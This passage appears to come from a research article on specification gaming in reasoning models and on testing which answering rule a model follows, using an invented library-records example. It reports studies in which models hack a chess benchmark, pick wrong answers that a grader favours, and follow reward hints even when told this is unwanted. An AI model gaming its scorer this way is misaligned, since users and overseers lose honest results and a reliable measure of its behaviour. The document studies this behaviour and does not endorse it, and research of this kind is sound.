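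*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming by two conditions. The model's developers or users must not have intended the action, and the evaluation must score it highly. Many implicit rules fail the second condition.

### The prompt and the scorer

A benchmark specifies its task twice, once in the prompt and once in the scorer, meaning the answer key and the points for each kind of answer. The two can disagree, which gives four possible results:

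| | Scorer gives credit | Scorer gives no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the prompt | intended success | good answer marked wrong |
| Answer breaks the prompt | possible gaming | ordinary error |

Suppose the prompt states the open-world rule, and the answer key lists "unknown" for whether Mara borrowed *Frankenstein*. A model that answers "no" breaks the rule and loses the point. It earns points for its answers about *Dracula* and the atlas, but those answers follow the rule. When the key applies the stated rule to every question, no answer that breaks the rule gets credit. The model's total may be misleadingly high because the test has few questions that distinguish models that follow the rule from those that don't, but the model earns every point with a correct answer.

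Breaking the prompt's instructions can raise an answer's score only where the scoring differs from those instructions. Accuracy-only grading differs from them if the prompt tells the model to abstain when unsure. The scoring that Creswell and colleagues described for their reasoning system also differs, because it counted a run that derived nothing useful as "false".

A test with no discriminating questions is a borderline case. On ProofWriter without its "unknown" questions, a model that follows the closed-world rule can score 100%, and every answer is also correct under the open-world rule. If evaluators meant the test to measure obedience to the open-world rule, the score is invalid, which is CAISI's concern. But the fault lies with the choice of questions, and it seems a stretch to say that the model exploited anything when it would have given the same answers on a well-designed test.

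### Three explanations and what they predict

An answer that breaks the prompt can have at least three causes. The instruction may have been ambiguous, and the model took it differently from the evaluator. The instruction may have been clear, but a habitual way of answering overrode it. Or the model may have chosen the answer it expected to score best. These explanations make different predictions:

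| Explanation | Clearer wording | A different rule | Different scoring information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | errors mostly disappear | answer changes correctly if the new rule is clear | no change, unless the model treats the scoring as a clue to the meaning |
| Habit | some errors remain | answer often stays the same | no change |
| Score-seeking | errors remain if they still seem to pay | answer changes if the model expects the scoring to change too | answer follows the score |

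Changing the prompt could help show why the model answered "no" about *Frankenstein*. If it misunderstood the instruction, adding "this list may be incomplete, so a missing title means unknown" should fix the answer. If it answers "no" out of habit, that sentence may help only sometimes, and telling it how answers are scored should make no difference. If it is seeking a higher score, it would switch to "unknown" when told that the grader rewards that answer, even if the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

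Scoring information can also be a legitimate part of the instructions. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) contains one multiple-choice prompt with no penalty for wrong answers, and another that deducts 1/(N − 1) points for each wrong answer, where N is the number of options, and allows the model to abstain. With four options, a blind guess under the second rule earns 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 points on average. A model that guesses under the first rule and abstains under the second is following the instructions. A test can detect score-seeking only if the scoring information conflicts with the instructions.

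The causes can also combine. In CROWN-QA, stating the rule removed only part of Gemma-4-12B's over-closure on the synthetic pairs, so the lack of a clear instruction can't explain all of its errors.

### What ambiguous instructions can show

The best-known dispute over ambiguity concerns chess. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) instructed models to win against a chess engine. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often hacked the benchmark by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

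Critics objected that an instruction to win doesn't specify which methods are allowed. Unwanted results that follow from poor instructions are better evidence about the instructions than about whoever received them. Suppose someone gives a new librarian a list of Mara's loans that doesn't include *Frankenstein*, asks whether Mara borrowed it, and is told "no". If they forgot to mention that the list was partial, they have no reason to doubt the librarian. But if they did mention it, and asked for "unknown" when the list couldn't settle the question, the same answer is a good reason to check the librarian's other work.

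Defenders reply that specification gaming has never implied malice or blame. Krakovna and colleagues describe a classic case in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles hitting the same green blocks, because its designers had rewarded it for hitting them. Nobody thought the boat was malicious, but its behaviour was still worth knowing about. Real instructions are also rarely complete, and designers make assumptions without noticing them, so it is useful to find out how carefully people need to specify a task before a system does what they want.

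This reply justifies doing the experiments, but not concluding from an ambiguous prompt that a model disregards instructions. Such a prompt mainly measures the model's default, as the CROWN-QA prompt without a rule did. ClosureBench supports stronger conclusions because its prompts list the matters on which the source is complete, and one model followed those prompts almost perfectly.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues make a similar argument about their own tests. They acknowledge that some of their settings may be ambiguous, but point out that in most of them at least one model rarely games the specification. This is somewhat reassuring, but a low rate in one model shows only that a model can find the intended reading. Another equally reasonable reader might interpret the task differently.

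### Habits that override instructions

Models can form habits when their training examples fit two rules at once. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Training could not separate the two rules because both earned the reward.

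Examples in a prompt can also fit both the intended rule and a wrong one. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022 to find tasks on which larger language models did worse, included a task called hindsight neglect. Each question described a bet, its odds and its outcome, and asked whether taking the bet had been the right decision. In the worked examples, good bets won and bad bets lost, so judging by the odds gave the same answers as judging by the outcome. In the final question the two rules gave different answers, for instance because a bad bet had paid off. Among models of the time, larger ones judged by the outcome more often. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend, so making models larger did not inevitably lead them to use the wrong rule.

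Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, studied how reasoning models answer clear questions that resemble famous ones. Their 164 questions are 84 competition mathematics problems with an added condition that changes the answer, and 80 classic puzzles made trivial. A language model proposed 1,100 variants of the mathematics problems, of which 84 passed automatic checks and a human review.

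In one puzzle, the rabbits from Fibonacci's breeding problem are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and went back to the usual growing sequence. In another case, a model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi and treated this as a typing error.

To separate habit from misreading, Jang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the opening of each reply reflected the question's conditions. Their main score is the percentage of correct answers among the replies that passed this check. The table gives this score for six pairs of models, first without and then with training or settings for long reasoning. The mathematics problems come from AIME and MATH500.

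| Models | Modified AIME | Modified MATH500 | Modified puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 59 / 49 | 56 / 48 | 41 / 39 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 45 / 33 | 51 / 35 | 74 / 38 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off / on | 46 / 24 | 55 / 27 | 74 / 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 55 / 49 | 61 / 49 | 66 / 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off / on | 59 / 50 | 57 / 56 | 70 / 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 58 / 57 | 42 / 40 | 80 / 66 |

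The reasoning version did worse in all 18 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny. The results for OpenAI's models were more mixed, with o3-mini scoring slightly higher than GPT-4o on the MATH500 problems.

The comparison depends on the choice of score. If all replies count, QwQ-32B beats Qwen2.5-32B on the puzzles by 38% to 30%, because it noted the conditions in 98% of its replies, compared with 73% for the older model. QwQ-32B misread the questions less often but was no better at acting on the conditions it noted.

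Jang and colleagues also tried clearer wording, adding a hint that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions as given. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, the best of three versions of the hint raised the score from 33% to 45% on the AIME problems and from 35% to 47% on the MATH500 problems. The rigidity persisted, as they emphasize, but the hint brought the model close to its scores with thinking off. A suspicion that the user had made a mistake may therefore explain much of the gap between the two modes. The margins of error are six to eight points, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

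Stopping the same model's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the modified AIME problems even more, to 54%, but cut its score on the original problems from 75% to 31%. Long reasoning evidently helps with hard problems, but it also gives the model more chances to revert to a familiar solution. The study covers only mathematics and puzzles, and it doesn't identify which part of reasoning training causes the problem.

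Newer models have habits like this too. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. GPT-4o was right 39.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 70.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.3%.

Extended thinking raised the overall scores of both newer models by about three points, which counts against the idea that more reasoning always strengthens habits. But it lowered some category scores by 20 points or more, and Tang suggests that the models were overthinking. Each category has only five questions, though. The paper describes ten runs per question, although it also gives a total of 300 replies per model, and its percentages fit three runs. If there were three runs, a 20-point drop would be three replies out of 15. BrainBench also has no formal human baseline.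 Its prompts contain no instructions on how to answer, so it measures the models' default behavior and can't show whether they override instructions.

A single word in the prompt can trigger a habit in a model. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that models look for a trick in questions labelled as riddles, even when there isn't one. People had the opposite bias but reached similar accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

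### Answers chosen for the score

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested score-seeking more directly with multiple-choice questions in two of their eight settings. In the first, the prompt pairs a question from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, with a statement that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. A model games the test if it picks that answer. In the second, the model chooses between a misaligned action that would earn a high reward and an aligned one that would not.

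Every tested frontier model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. The MMLU setting had one of the three highest average rates of gaming. Across all eight settings, Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 gamed the least.

Ambiguity may explain some of this behaviour. A model could take the note about the grader as a sign that the user wants the option in the answer key, even if it is wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore added an instruction to choose a correct answer whether or not it gets a high score, and made similar additions in the other settings. Averaged over all eight settings, these instructions lowered the rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. They did not eliminate the behaviour, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

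Reinforcement learning seems to make specification gaming more common. It adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward, and developers use it to train reasoning models, often on mathematics and code that a program can check. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with more of this training gamed more often. The relative increase was 32% for OLMo 3 32B, 56% from DeepSeek V3 to R1, and up to 170% for the Mistral and Qwen pairs.

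The average increase was 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the other settings, which include both multiple-choice ones. These increases are relative, so a 43% increase would raise a rate of 20% to about 29%. Part of the increase in the more complicated settings may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough to game them. Ability is unlikely to matter in this way in a multiple-choice test, where gaming only requires picking a letter.

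*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to changing the scoring information alone. Its prompt contains an instruction and a hint that a different output, an odd number, would earn a reward. The experiments compared OpenAI's released o3 with two checkpoints from early and late in its reinforcement learning. During training, the model increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade" as well as a "reward", but it did not follow the hint when the same field was labelled "cost" or "loss". Score-seeking would produce this difference, unlike a habit of obeying any conspicuous hint.

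Clearer wording helped here too, but the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted, or that a human would review its reasoning. It did so more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, which had apparently had further safety training.

Models may doubt what a prompt says about the grader. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, avoided this problem by using training to change what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python) while the developer prefers ordinary loops. In the second, these preferences are reversed. They then measured how often each copy used comprehensions. If the first copy did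 so 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

The conflict between the grader and another authority is essential because, if the documents described only the grader's preference, the model might infer that users also wanted comprehensions and use them to be helpful.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. They checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to exploit flawed rewards. The gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

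These results make score-seeking a credible explanation for some behaviour, at least in models fresh from reinforcement learning. But none of the experiments used questions about missing information, so they provide little evidence on why models over-close or under-close.

### Errors that lose points

Under-closure, the usual ClosureBench error, always loses the point. It satisfies neither the prompt nor the scorer, so it isn't specification gaming as Krakovna and colleagues define it, and it fails the second condition set by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. It doesn't fit CAISI's account of cheating either, because the model hasn't solved the task at all.

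A model that loses a point may still have been trying to earn it. Apollo Research points out that a model can reason about what an evaluation rewards and get it wrong. For example, it may correctly recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, then wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. A model could likewise answer "unknown" in ClosureBench because it expects graders to reward caution. That would be score-seeking, but a failed attempt at gaming. Nothing in the ClosureBench results points to this, and a habit of treating unstated facts as unknown is a simpler explanation.

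A model may have been rewarded in training for following an implicit rule that loses points on a test. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can exploit a reward through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without reasoning about the reward. Guessing could have a similar origin, since Mohamadi and colleagues found with Qwen3.5-4B that the penalties used in training can set how readily a model guesses. If developers reward guesses in training, the model may keep guessing when a prompt asks it to abstain.

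On a benchmark that counts only correct answers, such guesses would meet both of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' conditions, because nobody intended them and they raise the score. The same guesses would count as ordinary mistakes on a benchmark that deducts enough points for errors, because they would lower the score.

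## How to test which rule a model follows

An evaluator can identify the rule that best describes a model's answers without seeing its weights or training data. The evaluator needs a set of questions for which the candidate rules give different answers, and a prompt in which they can change the instructed rule.

### The procedure

1. Write down the candidate rules before running the model, including crude ones like "no matching sentence, so false". An evaluator who invents rules after seeing the answers will nearly always find one that fits.
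2. List the answer that each rule predicts for each kind of question.
3. Collect discriminating questions until every pair of candidate rules disagrees on a good number of them.
4. Add control questions, some with the correct answer "true" and some with "false".
5. Run the model, make a per-outcome breakdown, and count how many of the answers each rule predicts.
6. Change the rule in the prompt but keep the facts and the questions.
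7. Group the versions of each question, and count a group as right only if the model answers every version correctly.
8. Repeat the test with the same rules in different words.

Listing the predictions shows which questions the test still lacks. For Mara's library record, four candidate rules give these answers:

| Rule | She borrowed *Dracula* (listed) | She borrowed *Carmilla* (follows from the late fee) | She borrowed *Frankenstein* (not listed) | She did not borrow *Frankenstein* |
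|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world | true | true | unknown | unknown |
| Closed-world | true | true | false | true |
| "No matching sentence, so false" | true | false | false | false |
| Always "false" | false | false | false | false |

An evaluator who asked only whether Mara borrowed *Frankenstein* could recognize the open-world rule but couldn't tell the other three apart. Asking about the negated statement distinguishes the closed-world rule from the two crude rules, and asking about the listed title distinguishes the crude rules from each other.

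Rewording the instruction can change the result a lot. Moon stated the same 75% threshold in four ways, and the average abstention rates across the 12 checkpoints were 10%, 20%, 24% and 35%. The lowest rate came from a plain instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure and otherwise abstain. The highest came from a version that suggested the reply "I don't know" and listed the points for each outcome. An evaluator who tried only one wording would not have seen this variation.

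### An invented example

Suppose a library's records list which services each reader may and may not use. An evaluator gives a model 100 statements, such as "Mara may use the map room", and tells it to answer "unknown" if the records don't show whether a statement is true.

Forty of the statements are controls. The record supports 20 of them, including 10 that follow only from a rule such as "anyone with a researcher's card may use the map room", and explicitly contradicts the other 20. The model gets all 40 right. The other 60 are discriminating questions, where the record doesn't settle whether the reader may use the service. The model answers "false" to 51 of them, "unknown" to 6 and "true" to 3.

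The closed-world rule predicts "false" for all 60 questions, so it matches 51 answers, or 85%. The instructed rule matches 6, or 10%. Neither matches the three "true" answers, which the evaluator should read individually in case the questions are faulty. The perfect score on the controls rules out the possibility that the model always answers "false". Because ten of the controls require applying a rule, the score also rules out the possibility that the model answers "false" whenever it finds no matching sentence.

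With 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 93% for the closed-world rule and 4% to 21% for the instructed rule, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

These intervals assume that the questions are independent. If the evaluator made the 60 questions by swapping names in 12 templates, and the model treats all questions from the same template alike, the test effectively has closer to 12 questions than 60. Ten "false" answers out of 12 would give an interval from about 52% to 98%. It would help to use more varied questions or to calculate the interval from whole groups of related questions. Min and colleagues did the latter for CROWN-QA by drawing 10,000 random samples of complete pairs or sets and taking the range that contained the middle 95% of the scores.

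### Changing the instruction

Stating the closed-world rule instead would be a poor test of this model, because its score on the 60 discriminating questions would rise from 10% to 85% even if none of its answers changed.

A better choice is an instruction under which the model's usual answer is wrong. For permissions, one natural candidate is that anything the record doesn't forbid is allowed. The correct answer to all 60 questions is then "true", while the controls keep their answers. Here are three results the evaluator might get:

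| Result | Answers to the 60 discriminating questions | "True" controls right | "False" controls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 51 "false", 6 "unknown", 3 "true" | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Correct change | 55 "true", 5 "false" | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Controls change too | 55 "true", 5 "false" | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

If the answers don't change, the closed-world rule explains 85% of them under two different instructions. This makes a much stronger case that the closed-world rule is the model's implicit rule, because the answers evidently don't depend on what the prompt states.

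After a correct change, the new instructed rule explains 92% of the answers, so the model can stop following the closed-world rule when told to. The closed-world rule still describes its answers to the first prompt, and the evaluator has to find out why. The open-world instruction may have been unclear, which rewording it would show, or the model may avoid the answer "unknown", which neither of the other two instructions requires. A locally closed prompt could test the second explanation, because it makes "unknown" correct for some services and "false" correct for others.

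In the third case, the model also answers "true" to 14 statements that the record explicitly contradicts. The instruction seems to have made it say "true" more often, whatever the record contains. Its answers to the 60 discriminating questions are the same as after a correct change, so only the controls show the problem.

When the two versions of each question are scored as a pair, a model must answer "unknown" under the first instruction and "true" under the second to get the pair right. A model that picks each of three answers with equal probability gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the pairs right on average, or about 7 out of 60. It would get 12 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score below 12 is weak evidence of any ability to switch. If the closed-world version is added, the same model gets all three versions right for 1/27 of the questions on average, or about 2 out of 60.

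Models rarely pick all three answers equally often. A model that never answered "false" and chose between "unknown" and "true" by coin toss would get a quarter of the pairs right. The evaluator can correct for this by calculating the chance level from the model's answer rates.

A report of the group score should also include the separate results for each instruction. The model in the example got only 6 questions right under the first instruction, so its group score can't exceed 10% even if it follows the second instruction perfectly.

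### Where the method comes from

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to test examples from ten datasets, usually changing the correct answer. In a task about the order of events, for instance, the experts changed "once she was picked" to "before she was picked". An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model's consistency is the share of sets that it gets entirely right. On DROP, a reading test that involves numbers, one model scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and its consistency was 39.0%.

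Contrast sets usually change the facts or the question but not the answering rule. This exposes models that rely on surface cues, but a model that follows the closed-world rule would pass any set whose correct answers are all "true" or "false".

CheckList, the method Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues present in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), borrows from software testing. It has three kinds of test: simple questions with known answers, changes to the input that shouldn't affect the answer, and changes that should move the answer in a known direction. In one test of the second kind, they swapped place names in tweets to airlines, which shouldn't affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Google's commercial tool gave a different result 20.8% of the time. Control questions under a changed rule correspond to the second kind of test, and discriminating questions to the third. Belardinelli and colleagues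 credit this work for the way ClosureBench groups its questions.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and addition in number systems other than base 10. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all usually did much worse under the altered rules. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 98.2% of two-digit additions right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base-9 score rose to 88.4%, so much of the gap depended on how the prompt presented the task. These models are long out of date, so the scores are useful mainly for what they show about the method.

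One of the tasks shows why discriminating questions need a separate score. The models had to write programs in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. On the full set of 164 problems, GPT-4's first attempt was right 68.2% of the time, down from 87.4% in ordinary Python. On the 53 problems where an ordinary Python solution would fail under the new rule, its score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. The other problems worked like controls, and including them made the drop look less than half as large.

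ClosureBench later applied this approach to missing information, and CROWN-QA varied the source's coverage instead of the rule.

### What can mislead an evaluator

A model may respond to a cue word, such as "complete", instead of the rule. Researchers can test for this by expressing completeness in other words and using the cue word where it doesn't apply to the question, as Min and colleagues did in CROWN-QA. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B got both versions right in 94.9% of the pairs that stated outright whether the list was complete or partial. This fell to 33.3% when the text prominently mentioned a complete source that didn't establish whether the entries shown were complete. The same change lowered Claude Haiku 4.5 from 100% to 75.6% and Gemma-4-12B from 99.4% to 61.5%. Some other cues can be found without running a model. Qiu and colleagues recommend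 measuring surface features of the evidence for each correct answer, which would reveal, for instance, that passages labelled insufficient are much shorter than the rest.

Adding an answer option can also change a model's behaviour even when the rule stays the same, as Moon's "I abstain" line did. If only the open-world prompt offers "unknown", the model may give that answer more often because it is offered, not because of the rule. Every version should therefore offer the same options. Running the prompt once with the options but no rule shows how often the model picks each option anyway. The order of the options can matter too, so when models chose between two lettered options, Moon asked each question in both orders and averaged the results.

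Faulty labels are most likely in the discriminating questions, because it is hard to be sure that a text doesn't settle a question. A second person should label these questions without seeing the answer key or the model's answers. Qiu and colleagues had people check 250 examples of supposedly insufficient evidence, and 10.8% were invalid. For questions about whether a phrase appears in a document, a program can do part of the checking. Min and colleagues used one to confirm that the phrase was missing from every displayed text.

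A similar error rate would hardly affect the library example. If the records actually contradicted six of the 60 statements, and the model had answered "false" to all six, the closed-world rule would still explain 45 of the remaining 54 answers, or 83%. But the same number of faulty labels could easily produce a five-point difference between two models.

Researchers handle replies without a readable answer in different ways. Belardinelli and colleagues count them as wrong. Wu and colleagues left out the open models they tried because so many replies were unusable. For models that reason at length before answering, Moon counts a reply that runs out of space during the reasoning as an abstention. In an open-world test, that choice would give a model points for unfinished replies, since "unknown" is the correct answer to every discriminating question. The safest approach is to give unreadable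 replies their own column in the breakdown and to calculate the share each rule explains both with and without them.

Even complete replies can be hard to classify. Moon tested two graders against checked labels for 240 randomly chosen replies. A language model agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time, while a program that looked for set phrases and listed answers agreed 83.8%. For one reasoning model's replies, the language-model grader counted 20% as abstentions and a phrase-matching rule counted 1%. An evaluator should read a sample of replies before trusting either kind of grader.

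A model that can state a rule may still fail to apply it. Wu and colleagues tested for this by asking a much simpler question about each altered rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, which tests whether a model knows that 8 is the highest digit. GPT-4 got 90% of these right but only 38.6% of the additions, so misunderstanding the instruction can't explain most of its errors. GPT-3.5 got only 25.9% of the simple questions about the invented Python right, so its low score on the full task, 10.6%, is little evidence of whether it could have applied the rule if it had understood it.

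For the library test, the simple question could be what to answer if a record neither allows nor forbids a service. The evaluator should ask it in a separate conversation, because answering it might lead the model to apply the rule in the test. If the model replies "unknown" and then answers "false" about the map room, it can state the rule but doesn't apply it. If it gets the simple question wrong, the evaluator should rewrite the instruction before drawing conclusions about the model's implicit rule.

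The altered version may also be harder. Wu and colleagues note that sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and that base 11 needs an extra symbol. Comparing the controls under each instruction helps, since a generally harder task should lower those scores too. Researchers can also give both versions to people. Gardner and colleagues answered part of their own test and scored about 94% on both the original and the edited film reviews. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can work out whom a text refers to, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so greater difficulty may account for part of the model's drop from 70.5 to 55.4.

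### Costs and limits

Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes to edit each example in most of their datasets. At that rate, writing the 100 library statements would take two to five hours, plus time for a second person to check them. Changing the instruction adds little work because only the answer key has to change with it. But with three instructions, three wordings of each and three runs, 100 questions produce 2,700 replies. Halving the width of the confidence intervals would require about four times as many discriminating questions, or 240.

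Gardner and colleagues advise dataset creators to write their own contrast sets and publish them with the dataset. They also advise against picking questions because a particular model fails them, since the test would then reflect that model's quirks. The same applies to discriminating questions, which an evaluator can choose using only the candidate rules.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model departs from the intended behaviour but can't confirm that it doesn't, because nobody can test every variation. The list of candidate rules may also omit the one the model follows. If the answers suggest another rule, it needs testing on new questions, because it was chosen to fit the old answers. A rule that predicts a model's answers about short library records may not predict its answers about search results or medical histories. In ClosureBench, DeepSeek V4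 Flash's main error reversed when the questions involved two sources instead of one.

The procedure finds the rule that best fits the model's answers, but it doesn't show why the model gave them. In the library example, the model might look for a matching entry or rule and answer "false" when it finds none. It might assume that every record is complete. Or its training might have rewarded definite answers and made "false" its default when the record contains no support. All three explanations predict the same 51 answers. Telling the model that the record has gaps could produce evidence against the second explanation, but distinguishing the other two would require evidence from the model's training or internal workings, such as the fine-tuning experiments by Højmark and colleagues.
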